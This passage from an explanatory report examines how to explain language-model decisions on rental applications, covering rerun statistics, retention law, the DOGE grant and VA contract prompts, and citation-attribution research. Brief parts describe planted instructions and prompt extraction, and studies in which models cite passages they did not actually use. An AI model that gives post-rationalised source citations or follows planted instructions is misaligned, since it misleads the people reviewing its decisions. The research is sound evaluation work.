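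Other customers' traffic can thus affect the agency's decision, and the agency has no way of recording that traffic. The engineers removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can accept that delay, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to apply the fix.

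The problem is probably smaller for a one-word verdict than the figure of 80 texts suggests. A biography of 1,000 fragments can diverge at many points, while a single word should vary only when "refuse" and "approve" are nearly tied. If the model writes a long analysis before its verdict, its output can diverge at many points too. Removing the variation makes the system resolve a near-tie the same way every time, but it doesn't make the decision any better founded.

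### Fifty runs of one application

Suppose the agency runs the stored application 50 times without changing anything and gets 41 refusals and 9 approvals. These figures are illustrative, like all those for this case. The refusal rate is 82%, but another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different count. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

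Here *z* is a statistical constant, not the model's score. With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 69 to 90%. The earlier trial of 18 refusals in 20 runs has an interval of about 70 to 97%, so the two results are compatible, and the 50-run trial serves as the baseline below. If the agency needed more precision, 200 runs with the same refusal rate would narrow the interval to about 76 to 87%.

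The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Since server traffic can affect the output, the agency should spread the runs over different times of day instead of doing all 50 in one minute when traffic is low.

These numbers complicate Colorado's right to reconsideration, which the August draft by the Colorado Department of Law defines as repeating the decision-making process with the corrected data. If the agency uses a single run, an applicant who has corrected only a misspelt street name has about an 18% chance of approval, assuming the spelling has no effect. An applicant whose corrected income is 2.6 times the rent could still be refused, since the model refused in 7 of 20 runs at that income. One run cannot show whether the correction mattered, so the agency should compare refusal rates before and after it.

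### When the provider changes or retires the model

With a hosted model, the agency cannot save the parameters, which largely determine the output, or any instructions or filters that the provider adds on its own servers. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The agency has to record the model's version name in place of what it cannot save. A dated name is safer than a general one, which the provider may later assign to a different model, but even a fixed model can give slightly different numerical results after a change of hardware or software.

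Colorado's act will require developers to notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. The Colorado General Assembly defines these to include changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to materially affect outputs relevant to the system's intended use. But this duty has the same limit as the developers' other duties, so the provider of a general-purpose model may owe the agency no notice. The definition also excludes bug fixes that don't materially influence outputs, though a fix that makes no difference to most customers could still change the decision on a borderline application.

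The agency can check for unannounced changes itself by rerunning a few stored applications every week. If the file that gave 41 refusals in 50 runs now gave 30, the system would probably have changed, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about two times in a hundred. A fall from 41 to 37 would be too small to suggest a change with only 50 runs.

Once the provider retires a model, the agency can no longer run the decision again. Legal disputes can easily outlast a hosted model. In the dispute over the refused phone contract, more than five years passed between the first court ruling and the judgment of the Court of Justice. The agency should therefore do its reruns and any tests with altered inputs soon after a refusal, and store the results with the record. A deployer with an open-weight model can instead keep a copy of the parameters and the software that runs them.

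### How long to keep the record

Some retention duties already apply to automated decisions. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Since October 2025, California's civil-rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. Neither rule covers decisions about ordinary tenancies.

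From January 2027, Colorado's act requires deployers to keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after a decision. The Colorado General Assembly gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples but does not mention prompts or retrieved passages. The access right in the August draft requires more in practice. It entitles applicants to all the inputs about them and to any resulting score, classification or inference, which the agency can supply only if it has saved them. Crenshaw objects that the interim draft still requires disclosure of such outputs, because people could use a score to reverse-engineer a model. Even if the agency did not disclose the score, it would still need to store it for its own tests.

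The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Like the Act's other duties for Annex III systems, this one starts in December 2027 and probably won't cover the agency. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. The Act does not specify what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. A log of timestamps and error codes might be enough for some purposes but useless for running a decision again.

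The GDPR, by contrast, limits how long the agency may keep the record, because it forbids organisations to store personal data longer than its purpose requires. The file contains payslips and references, so the agency cannot keep it indefinitely in case it becomes useful. Keeping it for as long as the applicant could still bring a claim is easier to justify.

### What "the reason" means when identical runs disagree

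The nine approvals came from the same file, prompt, passages and settings as the 41 refusals, so no item in the file can explain why the original run ended in refusal instead of approval. That difference came from the random draw or, at temperature zero, from rounding. The file can explain only why refusal was likely. The income shortfall is a reason for the refusal in this sense if it raises the refusal rate to 82% from a much lower level.

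This kind of reason becomes weaker as the refusal rate falls. Suppose another applicant is refused, but reruns of the same file end in refusal only 10% of the time. A letter listing that applicant's weak points would be misleading, because the model usually approves the file despite them. The agency should treat such a refusal as a fluke and reconsider it.

The agency could reduce the role of chance by running each application five times and following the majority. An application that is refused in 82% of single runs would then be refused about 96% of the time, so the decision would depend more on the model's tendency, which an explanation can describe. But an application with a 50% refusal rate would still be refused half the time, and a person should decide those cases.

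The applicant fails the income test, so a program that strictly applied the agency's instructions would have refused all 50 times. The variation in the model's decisions shows that, in at least some runs, it did not treat the shortfall as an automatic ground for refusal.

### Whether to disclose the variation

None of the laws discussed above expressly requires a deployer to tell people that identical runs gave different answers. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft lets deployers add statistics, such as the most common outputs and the percentage of consumers who received each. Those figures describe results across different people, so they would not show that the same person could have received a different answer.

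The case for a duty to disclose rests on more general requirements. The same draft requires accurate reasons and prohibits misleading communications, and the GDPR requires an account of the principles "actually applied". The nine approvals show that the income rule did not determine the outcome. But if the agency writes, "We refused your application because your income is below 2.5 times the rent," the applicant will assume that the rule did.

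The agency can report its count in one sentence of the letter: "When we ran your application 50 more times without changing it, the system approved it 9 times." This could help the applicant decide whether to request a human review. A deployer might object that human decision-makers are inconsistent too, and that no one expects a letter to mention it. But the agency has no such count for a manager, who can't be expected to judge the same file afresh 50 times.

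## Disclosing the prompt

The agency has the system prompt in its stored record and could send it to the refused applicant today without running the model again. In two US government cases, the public learned far more from the prompts than officials had told the people affected. But a prompt is evidence of what the deployer asked for, and the model may have done something else.

### The case for disclosure

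The system prompt is the nearest thing a prompted decision system has to a statement of criteria. Someone at the agency wrote it in ordinary English before seeing the application, whereas nobody wrote the model's parameters one by one or can read them. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that people without technical training could in principle understand and examine such instructions, while most other ways of shaping a model's behaviour are opaque to them.

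The agency also fixed the wording of its prompt before the refusal, whereas a letter written afterwards can be fitted to the outcome.

Disclosure also lets people challenge a rule without proving how it affected their own case. The rental applicant would learn that the agency told the model to refuse anyone who "does not appear reliable overall", and could object that this is too vague to be fair. If the prompt told the model to prefer tenants without children, a regulator could object to that instruction on reading it. The same prompt can be disclosed to every applicant, whereas tests of what caused a refusal have to be repeated for each one.

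### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the federal National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. The grants were worth over $100 million. The judge who later heard the case, McMahon (2026), found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had chosen which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in grant administration before.

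NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. To find more grants to cancel, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

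According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions in this way. ChatGPT linked 1,057 of them (91%) to DEI. They included descriptions of a whaling museum's new pavilion, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. In *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, Rogelberg (2026) describes a grant for a new heating and cooling system, which ChatGPT linked to DEI because better preservation would give "diverse audiences" more access to the collection.

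The grantees learned none of this from their letters. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. DOGE staff had typed the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, at the bottom. He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

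The court, too, nearly missed the use of ChatGPT. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned generative AI. McMahon ordered the government to fill the gaps, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the use of ChatGPT.

### What the court drew from the prompt

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from terminating the grants (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

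McMahon's free speech ruling relied heavily on the wording of the question. She held that asking whether a project relates "at all" to DEI is a "purely ideological filter", whose only purpose is to find viewpoints that the government wants to suppress. She thought that ChatGPT had often applied the filter incoherently, but this did not matter, because the prompt was direct evidence that the government had set out to penalise a viewpoint.

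On equal protection, she relied partly on what the prompt left out. Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid using race, religion or sex, and he testified that he had done nothing to prevent racial discrimination. ChatGPT's explanations often mentioned little besides those traits. It linked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens after the Civil War, to DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. When asked under oath why that made the documentary DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

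McMahon also compared two projects about veterans and concluded that ethnicity explained why ChatGPT's answers differed. It returned "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would read war literature.

The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

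Some of these findings are better supported than others. McMahon wrote that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT classified a grant solely because it involved a protected trait such as race. This causal claim rests mainly on the model's own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its classifications. The two veterans' projects differed in content and format as well as ethnicity, so a stricter test would have deleted "Chinese American" from the first description and asked again. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed that the officials wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with a neutrally worded question. Her ruling does not depend on either point, because Fox adopted the explanations and defended several of them under oath. A refused tenant whose landlord gave no sworn testimony would have a much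 weaker case.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In the other case, the author of the prompt published it himself. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, started at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025 and began writing a tool to review its contracts the next day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had tens of thousands. The tool labelled contracts that the department could do without as "munchable". It flagged more than 2,000, and the investigative news organisation ProPublica found that the department later cancelled at least two dozen of them.

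Lavingia put a version of the code online in late March. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* goes through the prompt line by line with experts in AI and government purchasing. The central instruction was to spare "direct patient care" and to flag services that were "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or that the department's own staff could easily do. The prompt set the cut-off at "Level 2+" but did not explain how to count the layers. It listed tasks that staff could easily take over, but did not include information about whether the department had the staff to do them. One line instructed the model to distinguish medical from psychosocial support without specifying which to keep.

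Other instructions pulled in opposite directions:

| Told to keep | Told to flag | What can fall under both |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care | "Healthcare technology management" and data management | Software that hospitals use to track patients' treatment |
| Maintenance of critical medical equipment | "Healthcare technology management" | Servicing of hospital devices |
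| Audits of medical billing and coding | Administrative consulting and other "soft services" | An outside firm that checks billing records |

The prompt contained no rule for deciding which side should take priority. The model flagged many audit contracts as soft services, although the prompt listed audits under "IMPORTANT EXCEPTIONS". It flagged one such contract even though its own output described the contract as essential for accurate medical records and billing.

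The prompt also showed some of its revision history. A list of clarifications "based on past analysis errors" began at number 2, and every item was an instruction to flag something the model had previously spared. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found no correction in the other direction. A contractor could use this history, which no test of an individual contract would have revealed, to argue that the review was biased towards cancellation.

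The published prompt could not show why the department ended a particular contract. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancellation, and the department described several rounds of review by its own experts. Some employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

### What the model did with the instructions

Both cases are useful for a second purpose, because the outputs are public too. They can be compared with the instructions.

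The simplest instruction to check is Fox's limit of less than 120 characters. The explanation for a history of plastics in American cities, as the judgment quotes it, has more than 170 characters, and the one for the heating system has about 150. Rogelberg quotes a longer version of the prompt that also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". The plastics explanation contains "this description", and the answer about the West Texas veterans contains "this initiative". Either ChatGPT ignored the ban or Fox added it after those answers. A disclosed template doesn't show which happened, but a record of the exact prompt sent with each grant would.

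If a model can miss a limit that anyone can check by counting, its compliance with "reliable overall" cannot be taken for granted.

A prominent instruction can also have almost no effect. The instruction to flag DEI contracts appeared in three places in the VA prompt, yet the model flagged very few on that ground. The likely reason, according to ProPublica's experts, is that the code passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and such details rarely appear in the opening pages. Someone who read the instructions without the code would have overestimated how much DEI mattered. In its justifications, the model most often used the two vague lines about layers of care and in-house staff, and it flagged over 500 contracts as easy to bring in-house. Those counts show which reasons the model wrote down, which is weaker evidence than a test of what changed its answer.

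A model can also apply a rule that nobody wrote. For one contract, the first stage of the tool returned "not found" in every field. The model still flagged it, reasoning that "without evidence" of clinical support it could assume the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The prompt did not tell the model to treat missing information as a reason to cancel. If the rental model treats an unexplained gap in employment the same way, the applicant could read the whole system prompt without finding the rule that led to the refusal.

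Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment among those that ChatGPT assessed. ChatGPT linked two of them (18%) to DEI, compared with 91% of all the grants. The question was the same for all 11, so the prompt cannot explain why two came out differently. The wording of the descriptions might explain it, since the other flagged project mentioned climate change. It might also be chance, which Fox's spreadsheet can't rule out because it records one answer for each grant rather than a refusal rate.

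Small changes in what a prompt asks for can matter as much as changes in the criteria. In the hiring tests by Roy and colleagues described earlier, a model gave a weakened résumé a clearly lower score but still shortlisted it every time when asked for a yes or no. Fox's prompt made a "Yes" more likely by requiring a binary answer and by including the words "at all", which set the threshold as low as possible. Asking how central DEI was to each project, on a scale from 0 to 10, would probably have separated the Roman laws from a diversity training course.

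A prompt can introduce bias through sentences that state no criterion for the decision. Neumann and colleagues cite research that found bias from both the role a prompt assigns to the model and background information about the user. For example, a lettings agency might open its prompt with "You are a cautious agent who protects the landlord's income" and insert the applicant's age and current neighbourhood from its database. A reader looking for the grounds of refusal would probably skip both sentences. To find out whether they matter, the agency would have to change them and count refusals for different groups of applicants.

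Finally, the model's answer may not decide the outcome. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to cancel a grant, but DOGE also cancelled grants without one. Rogelberg reports that DOGE kept only 42 of the grants it had put to ChatGPT, which means it cancelled more than 60 that ChatGPT had not linked to DEI. McDonald had asked Fox to spare projects whose explanation showed no DEI component, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon found that they also targeted grants because the previous administration had awarded them. Disclosing the prompt to those 60 or so grantees would distract them from the actual reason their grants were cancelled.

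### Deleting an instruction

A deployer can find out whether an instruction affected a decision by removing it and running the case again. This test applies the definition of cause given at the beginning to the prompt instead of the file. The agency deletes only the instruction to refuse an applicant who "does not appear reliable overall".

Suppose that refusals then fall from 41 to 27 in 50 runs. (These figures, like all those for the rental case, are illustrative.) The refusal rate drops from 82% to 54%, a difference of 28 percentage points. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured in *n* runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

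(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With these counts, the interval runs from about 11 to 45 points. The clause therefore made refusal more likely, but the agency can't say very precisely by how much.

The agency should check that the drop is not a side effect of editing the prompt. It could delete a clause that should be irrelevant, such as the one about unpaid rent, since this applicant owes nothing. If the model still refuses 40 times in 50, the reliability clause caused the drop. If refusals also fall to 27, the model is reacting to a shorter list of grounds for refusal, regardless of which ground was removed.

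The 27 remaining refusals must have other causes, and the income shortfall is the obvious candidate. The test also doesn't identify what in the file made the applicant look unreliable. It could be the employment gap, the late payment or something in a reference. The agency can narrow this down by replacing the phrase instead of deleting it. If it writes "has unpaid rent or has given false information" and refusals stay near 27, the original phrase was leading the model to refuse the applicant over something outside that definition. The agency then has to test the file item by item.

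Long prompts make the method harder to apply. Deleting one of the VA prompt's three instructions about DEI would leave the other two in place, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the subject was irrelevant. Instructions that repeat each other have to be deleted together, like the two handbook passages that contain the same income rule, but a tester may not know which ones overlap. For a prompt with 30 instructions, at 50 runs per test, deleting each instruction on its own takes 1,500 runs, and deleting every pair takes 21,750. With 30 tests at the 95% level, one or two will appear to show an effect by chance even if no instruction matters, so the agency should repeat any striking result with fresh runs.

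This test works well on conflicting instructions. If a VA analyst had deleted the line about soft services and the model had stopped flagging billing audits, the department would have known the line was overriding the written exception. The analyst could then have fixed the prompt before anyone cancelled a contract.

Only someone who has the prompt can run such a test, which is a further argument for disclosure. With the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the file and access to the same model version, an applicant's adviser could delete the clause and count refusals without relying on the agency.

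### What AI companies publish

Providers also write system prompts, mostly for their own chatbots. According to Neumann and colleagues, most keep them confidential and some instruct their models not to reveal them. Others have begun to publish at least part of theirs, sometimes after public pressure. Anthropic and xAI, for example, have put prompts for their chatbots Claude and Grok online.

The published versions show how quickly a prompt can change. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted an instruction that Grok should not shy away from well-substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect". On 12 July it added a similar one. On 15 July it told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk. Grok had produced hate speech that month, which xAI attributed to unauthorised changes to the prompt. That explanation is the company's own diagnosis, not a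 controlled test, and Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of what their prompts do.

A deployer that changes its prompt this often has to disclose the version in force on the day of the refusal. Even that version may be only part of the model's instructions, because providers also set rules that a deployer cannot override and may never have seen.

Neumann and colleagues report that some jurisdictions now also require AI vendors to disclose prompts to show compliance. That duty would not necessarily cover the agency, which buys a model and writes its own instructions. In the humanities case, the grantees got the prompt only after they sued, because disclosure depended on a court's power to demand evidence.

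There is public support for going further. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about the system prompts of AI systems, and participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency. The survey covered AI systems in general, so it does not show how much seeing the prompt would help someone refused a flat.

### Secrecy and gaming

Deployers may want to keep prompts private for commercial and security reasons. Trade-secret law already limits how far commercial reasons can justify withholding them. The security concern is that someone who knows a prompt's exact wording can more easily write text that overrides it or gets around its safeguards.

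Secrecy is weak security, though. Neumann and colleagues describe online communities that extract prompts from chatbots and collect them. A deployer can publish its criteria and still use the permission rules and markings that blocked most planted instructions in the résumé tests by Roy and colleagues. The agency could also disclose the grounds for refusal and withhold the few lines that deal with manipulation. A regulator would need to see the whole prompt, since otherwise the agency could move an embarrassing criterion into the withheld part.

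The objection about gaming is more serious. After Lavingia published his code, VA contractors wrote to him, some to find out why they had lost a contract and others to make sure they would keep one. A contractor who read the code would know that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of a contract and spared contracts for "direct patient care". Putting that phrase on page one might save a contract without changing the service.

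Deployers should welcome some of the ways applicants respond to disclosure. If the rental applicant learns of the income rule and adds a second earner to the application, the landlord gets a tenant who can pay. Gaming becomes a problem when applicants can satisfy a criterion with words alone. A warm covering letter could influence whether someone "appears reliable overall", but an income figure checked against payslips is much harder to fake. The risk of gaming is therefore partly a sign of a badly chosen criterion, and secrecy prevents gaming only by applicants who have no contacts in the agency and no adviser who can guess the criterion.

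If the agency's prompt tells the model how to spot forged payslips, publishing the method would help forgers and tell honest applicants nothing they need. The agency can reasonably withhold it, unless suspected forgery was the reason for the refusal. In that case, the applicant needs to know at least which document the model flagged as suspect.

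## Tracing what the retrieved documents contributed

The income rule reached the model through retrieval, in passages P1 and P2, so the refused applicant would not find it in the agency's system prompt. To explain the refusal, the agency has to find out why the search fetched these passages and whether the model used them. A list of sources attached to the letter would explain neither, because it would show only what was in the input.

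### From the handbook to the model's input

Before anyone applies, software splits the handbook into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. When an application arrives, the software builds a search query from the case file, embeds it and ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the query's. It then inserts the top few passages into the foundation model's input. Other systems rank passages by shared words, and some combine the two methods.

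Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used a typical setup to answer questions from Wikipedia. They split articles into passages of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), picked 30 based on words shared with the question, re-ranked them with a second model and inserted the best five into the prompt. Each step can lose information relevant to the decision. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception, and a passage that ranks sixth never reaches the model that writes the answer. The agency should therefore store the whole shortlist with its scores, not just the three passages it inserted.

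Some systems also summarise passages before inserting them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test in which the summaries supported 86% of a system's citations, but the original documents supported only 12%. An agency with such a system has to store the summaries as well, since the model never received the handbook's own wording.

### Why the search fetched a passage

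In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) traced search scores back to individual words. The two embedding-based search models they tested behaved much like keyword search, even though embeddings are supposed to capture meaning. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the most influential words for one model and about half for the other.

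The search therefore probably returned P3 because the applicant's file mentions a late rent payment. The agency can check this by deleting the late payment from the query and searching again, which takes much less computation than running the language model.

Even if P3 then disappears from the results, the agency knows only why the search returned it. Randl and colleagues also measured how much each of ten inserted passages contributed to the answer. In 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset, the top-ranked passage was not among those the language model relied on most. The models were fairly small and the questions tested general knowledge, so the range may not apply to a lettings handbook, but it is wide enough to make a high search rank poor evidence of influence.

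### Correct and faithful citations

A deployer can tell the model to cite a passage for each statement, but the citations may not show what the model used. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. Suppose the model learned in training that landlords often want an income of 2.5 times the rent. It could rely on that to write that the applicant's income is too low, then cite P1 because P1 supports the statement. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

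They tested for this with Command R+, which its developer had trained to cite sources. They copied a few words of an answer into another passage and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered passage for those words in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when the search had returned the passage but the model had not cited it before.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the input. Across four datasets, the model switched citations in this way for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of statements.

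Khan and Bhuyan also added a control missing from the original study by counting how often the model cites the same passage without planted words. Passages the model had already cited for another statement were cited 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the model already cited. Those high rates therefore don't show that the planted words caused the citations. For uncited passages the control rate was zero, so the lower rates found with planted words remain valid. The gap between 57% and 14% could come from the model, the prompt or the scoring, and neither number is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

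The citation moved while the answer stayed the same, so it was not a reliable guide to where the answer came from. This holds even if, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, citing the cartoon passage might count as following the instruction to cite the passages once the words are in it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of another model and found that whether it cited a document depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document.

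In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked again. If the model still gave the original date, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Across six models, this was true of 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify. The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the answers from memory, about as often as for the others. Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the rate for a current commercial model is unknown.

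### Removing passages

The agency can test the retrieved passages as it tested the prompt's instructions, but this time replacing whatever it removes with neutral text. These trials use 50 runs each, instead of the 20 described at the beginning, and their figures are also illustrative.

| Passages removed | Refusals in 50 runs (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| none | 41 |
| P1 | 40 |
| P2 | 41 |
| P3 | 41 |
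| P1 and P2 | 24 |

As in the smaller trials, removing P1 or P2 alone does not reveal the income rule's effect, because both state the rule. Removing both lowers the refusal rate from 82% to 48%, a drop of 34 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 17 to 51.

P3 had no visible effect, but 50 runs are too few to reliably detect an effect of 10 points. The result also concerns only the handbook's passage about late payments. The late payment itself is still in the file and could count against the applicant without P3.

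Redundancy causes the same problem in experiments. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, planted several copies of a record in the input of small models and found that hiding any one copy no longer changed the answer. The answer could not show which copy a model had used, but tests could still identify which copies were each sufficient. Likewise, the agency's letter can name the income rule, which the applicant would want to contest, without choosing between P1 and P2.

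In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and a smaller open model on questions whose answers draw on more than one document, removing passages from the input. Removing two supporting passages together did far more harm than removing either one alone. The GPT-5.2 test shows that the method works on a commercial model whose internals the tester can't see.

*CoverSynth* (2026) points out that deleting a whole passage is a different test from deleting one quotation from it. If P1 also lists the documents an applicant must supply, deleting all of it tests two rules at once, so the agency should delete only the sentence about income.

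### Fitting a model to many removals

A system that inserts 40 passages has 780 possible pairs, which is too many to test one by one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, offer a shortcut that works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the passages, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Give the model only that subset and measure *f*, the probability that it assigns to its original output.
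3. Repeat this for many subsets.
4. Fit the equation log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if not.
5. Read each weight *w*ᵢ as the contribution of passage *i*.

The fitting method, LASSO, assumes that only a few passages matter and pushes small weights to zero. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for an input of 98 sentences. ContextCite also ranked planted instructions as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time, which could help an agency that suspects an applicant of hiding commands in a covering letter.

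In the rental case, random subsets would sometimes leave out both P1 and P2, so the fit would detect the income rule. If P3 never matters and the agency fits the refusal rates directly, without the logarithm or the LASSO penalty, P1 gets a weight of 18 percentage points and P2 a weight of 16, which add up to the joint effect of 34. But the same equation predicts that removing P1 alone lowers refusals by 18 points, while the actual drop was 2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail in this way when several sources contain the same information, and they recommend checking its predictions on subsets not used in the fit.

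Adding terms for combinations of passages solves this problem. In the rental figures, P1 alone adds 34 points, P2 alone adds 32, and a combined term subtracts 32 when both are present. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such terms in long inputs, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) does so with fewer model runs. The agency needs neither method, because three passages have only eight subsets. Testing each subset 50 times takes 400 runs, and the agency has already done 250.

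A deployer can also go wrong by attributing only the final word of the output. When ContextCite attributes a statement, it holds fixed everything the model wrote before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model writing that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age follows from the previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it. Similarly, if the rental model writes "income is below the required ratio" before "refuse", the handbook may seem irrelevant to the refusal. The agency should have the model generate its whole answer again for each subset.

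ContextCite also needs the probability of a given output. Anyone can compute this with an open-weight model, but many hosted services do not reveal it. The agency can estimate it by counting refusals over repeated runs, but 50 runs for each of 32 subsets would take 1,600 runs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution from text alone as "largely unexplored". Its method trains a separate model on a system's past outputs to estimate which sentences of the prompt influenced a given sentence. This avoids new runs of the original system, but an estimate from past patterns is weaker evidence about one refusal than a rerun of that case.

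Running the removals on a smaller model also saves money. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the smaller the substitute model, the less its results matched those of the target model. An agency that tested a small open model in place of its hosted one might therefore produce an explanation that doesn't hold for the hosted model.

### Changing the rule instead of removing it

Without P1 and P2, the model still refused 24 times in 50. It may have been applying an income ratio learned in training. To find out whether it follows the handbook's number, the agency can change 2.5 to 2.2 in both passages. This applicant's income is 2.3 times the rent, so it would meet the lower threshold. If the model follows the handbook, refusals should fall towards the 35% seen earlier when the applicant's income met the rule. If they stay near 82%, the model is either using its own ratio or refusing for another reason.

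Experiments by Abbas and colleagues suggest two precautions. Their first version changed dates in the passages but not in the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The agency therefore also has to change headings and the worked example in P2. The replacement should also be believable. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, but in 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

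Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite and found that it could not tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Removal measures how much a passage contributes to the probability of an output. That contribution can be small even when the model reads its answer from the passage, because another passage or the model's memory would supply the same answer. The agency needs removal to learn which passages changed the decision, and substitution to learn whether the model applied the number they contain.

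### Passages that the search missed

Removal tests cannot show the effect of a passage that was never in the input. Suppose the handbook also contains a passage, P4, which tells staff to disregard a career break if the applicant is now employed. The applicant's file describes the break as "not working, March to October", so a search that relies on shared nouns could easily miss P4.

Checking that a retrieved passage is on the right topic does not show that it can answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports a test that counted how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the count scored 0.993 at separating questions the passage could answer from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same subject as the passage. P3, for example, is about paying rent, but it might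 not cover a payment that was late because of a bank error.

For each item in the file that might count against the applicant, someone who knows the handbook should look up the relevant rule. The stored shortlist shows whether the search found that rule but ranked it too low. The agency can insert P4 and run the case again. If refusals clearly fall, P4's absence was a cause of the refusal. The agency should then decide the application again with P4 included, because the model did not apply the agency's own rules. If the handbook is short, the agency can avoid the problem by inserting all of it, though the longer input may itself change the results.

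### Retrieved records about the applicant

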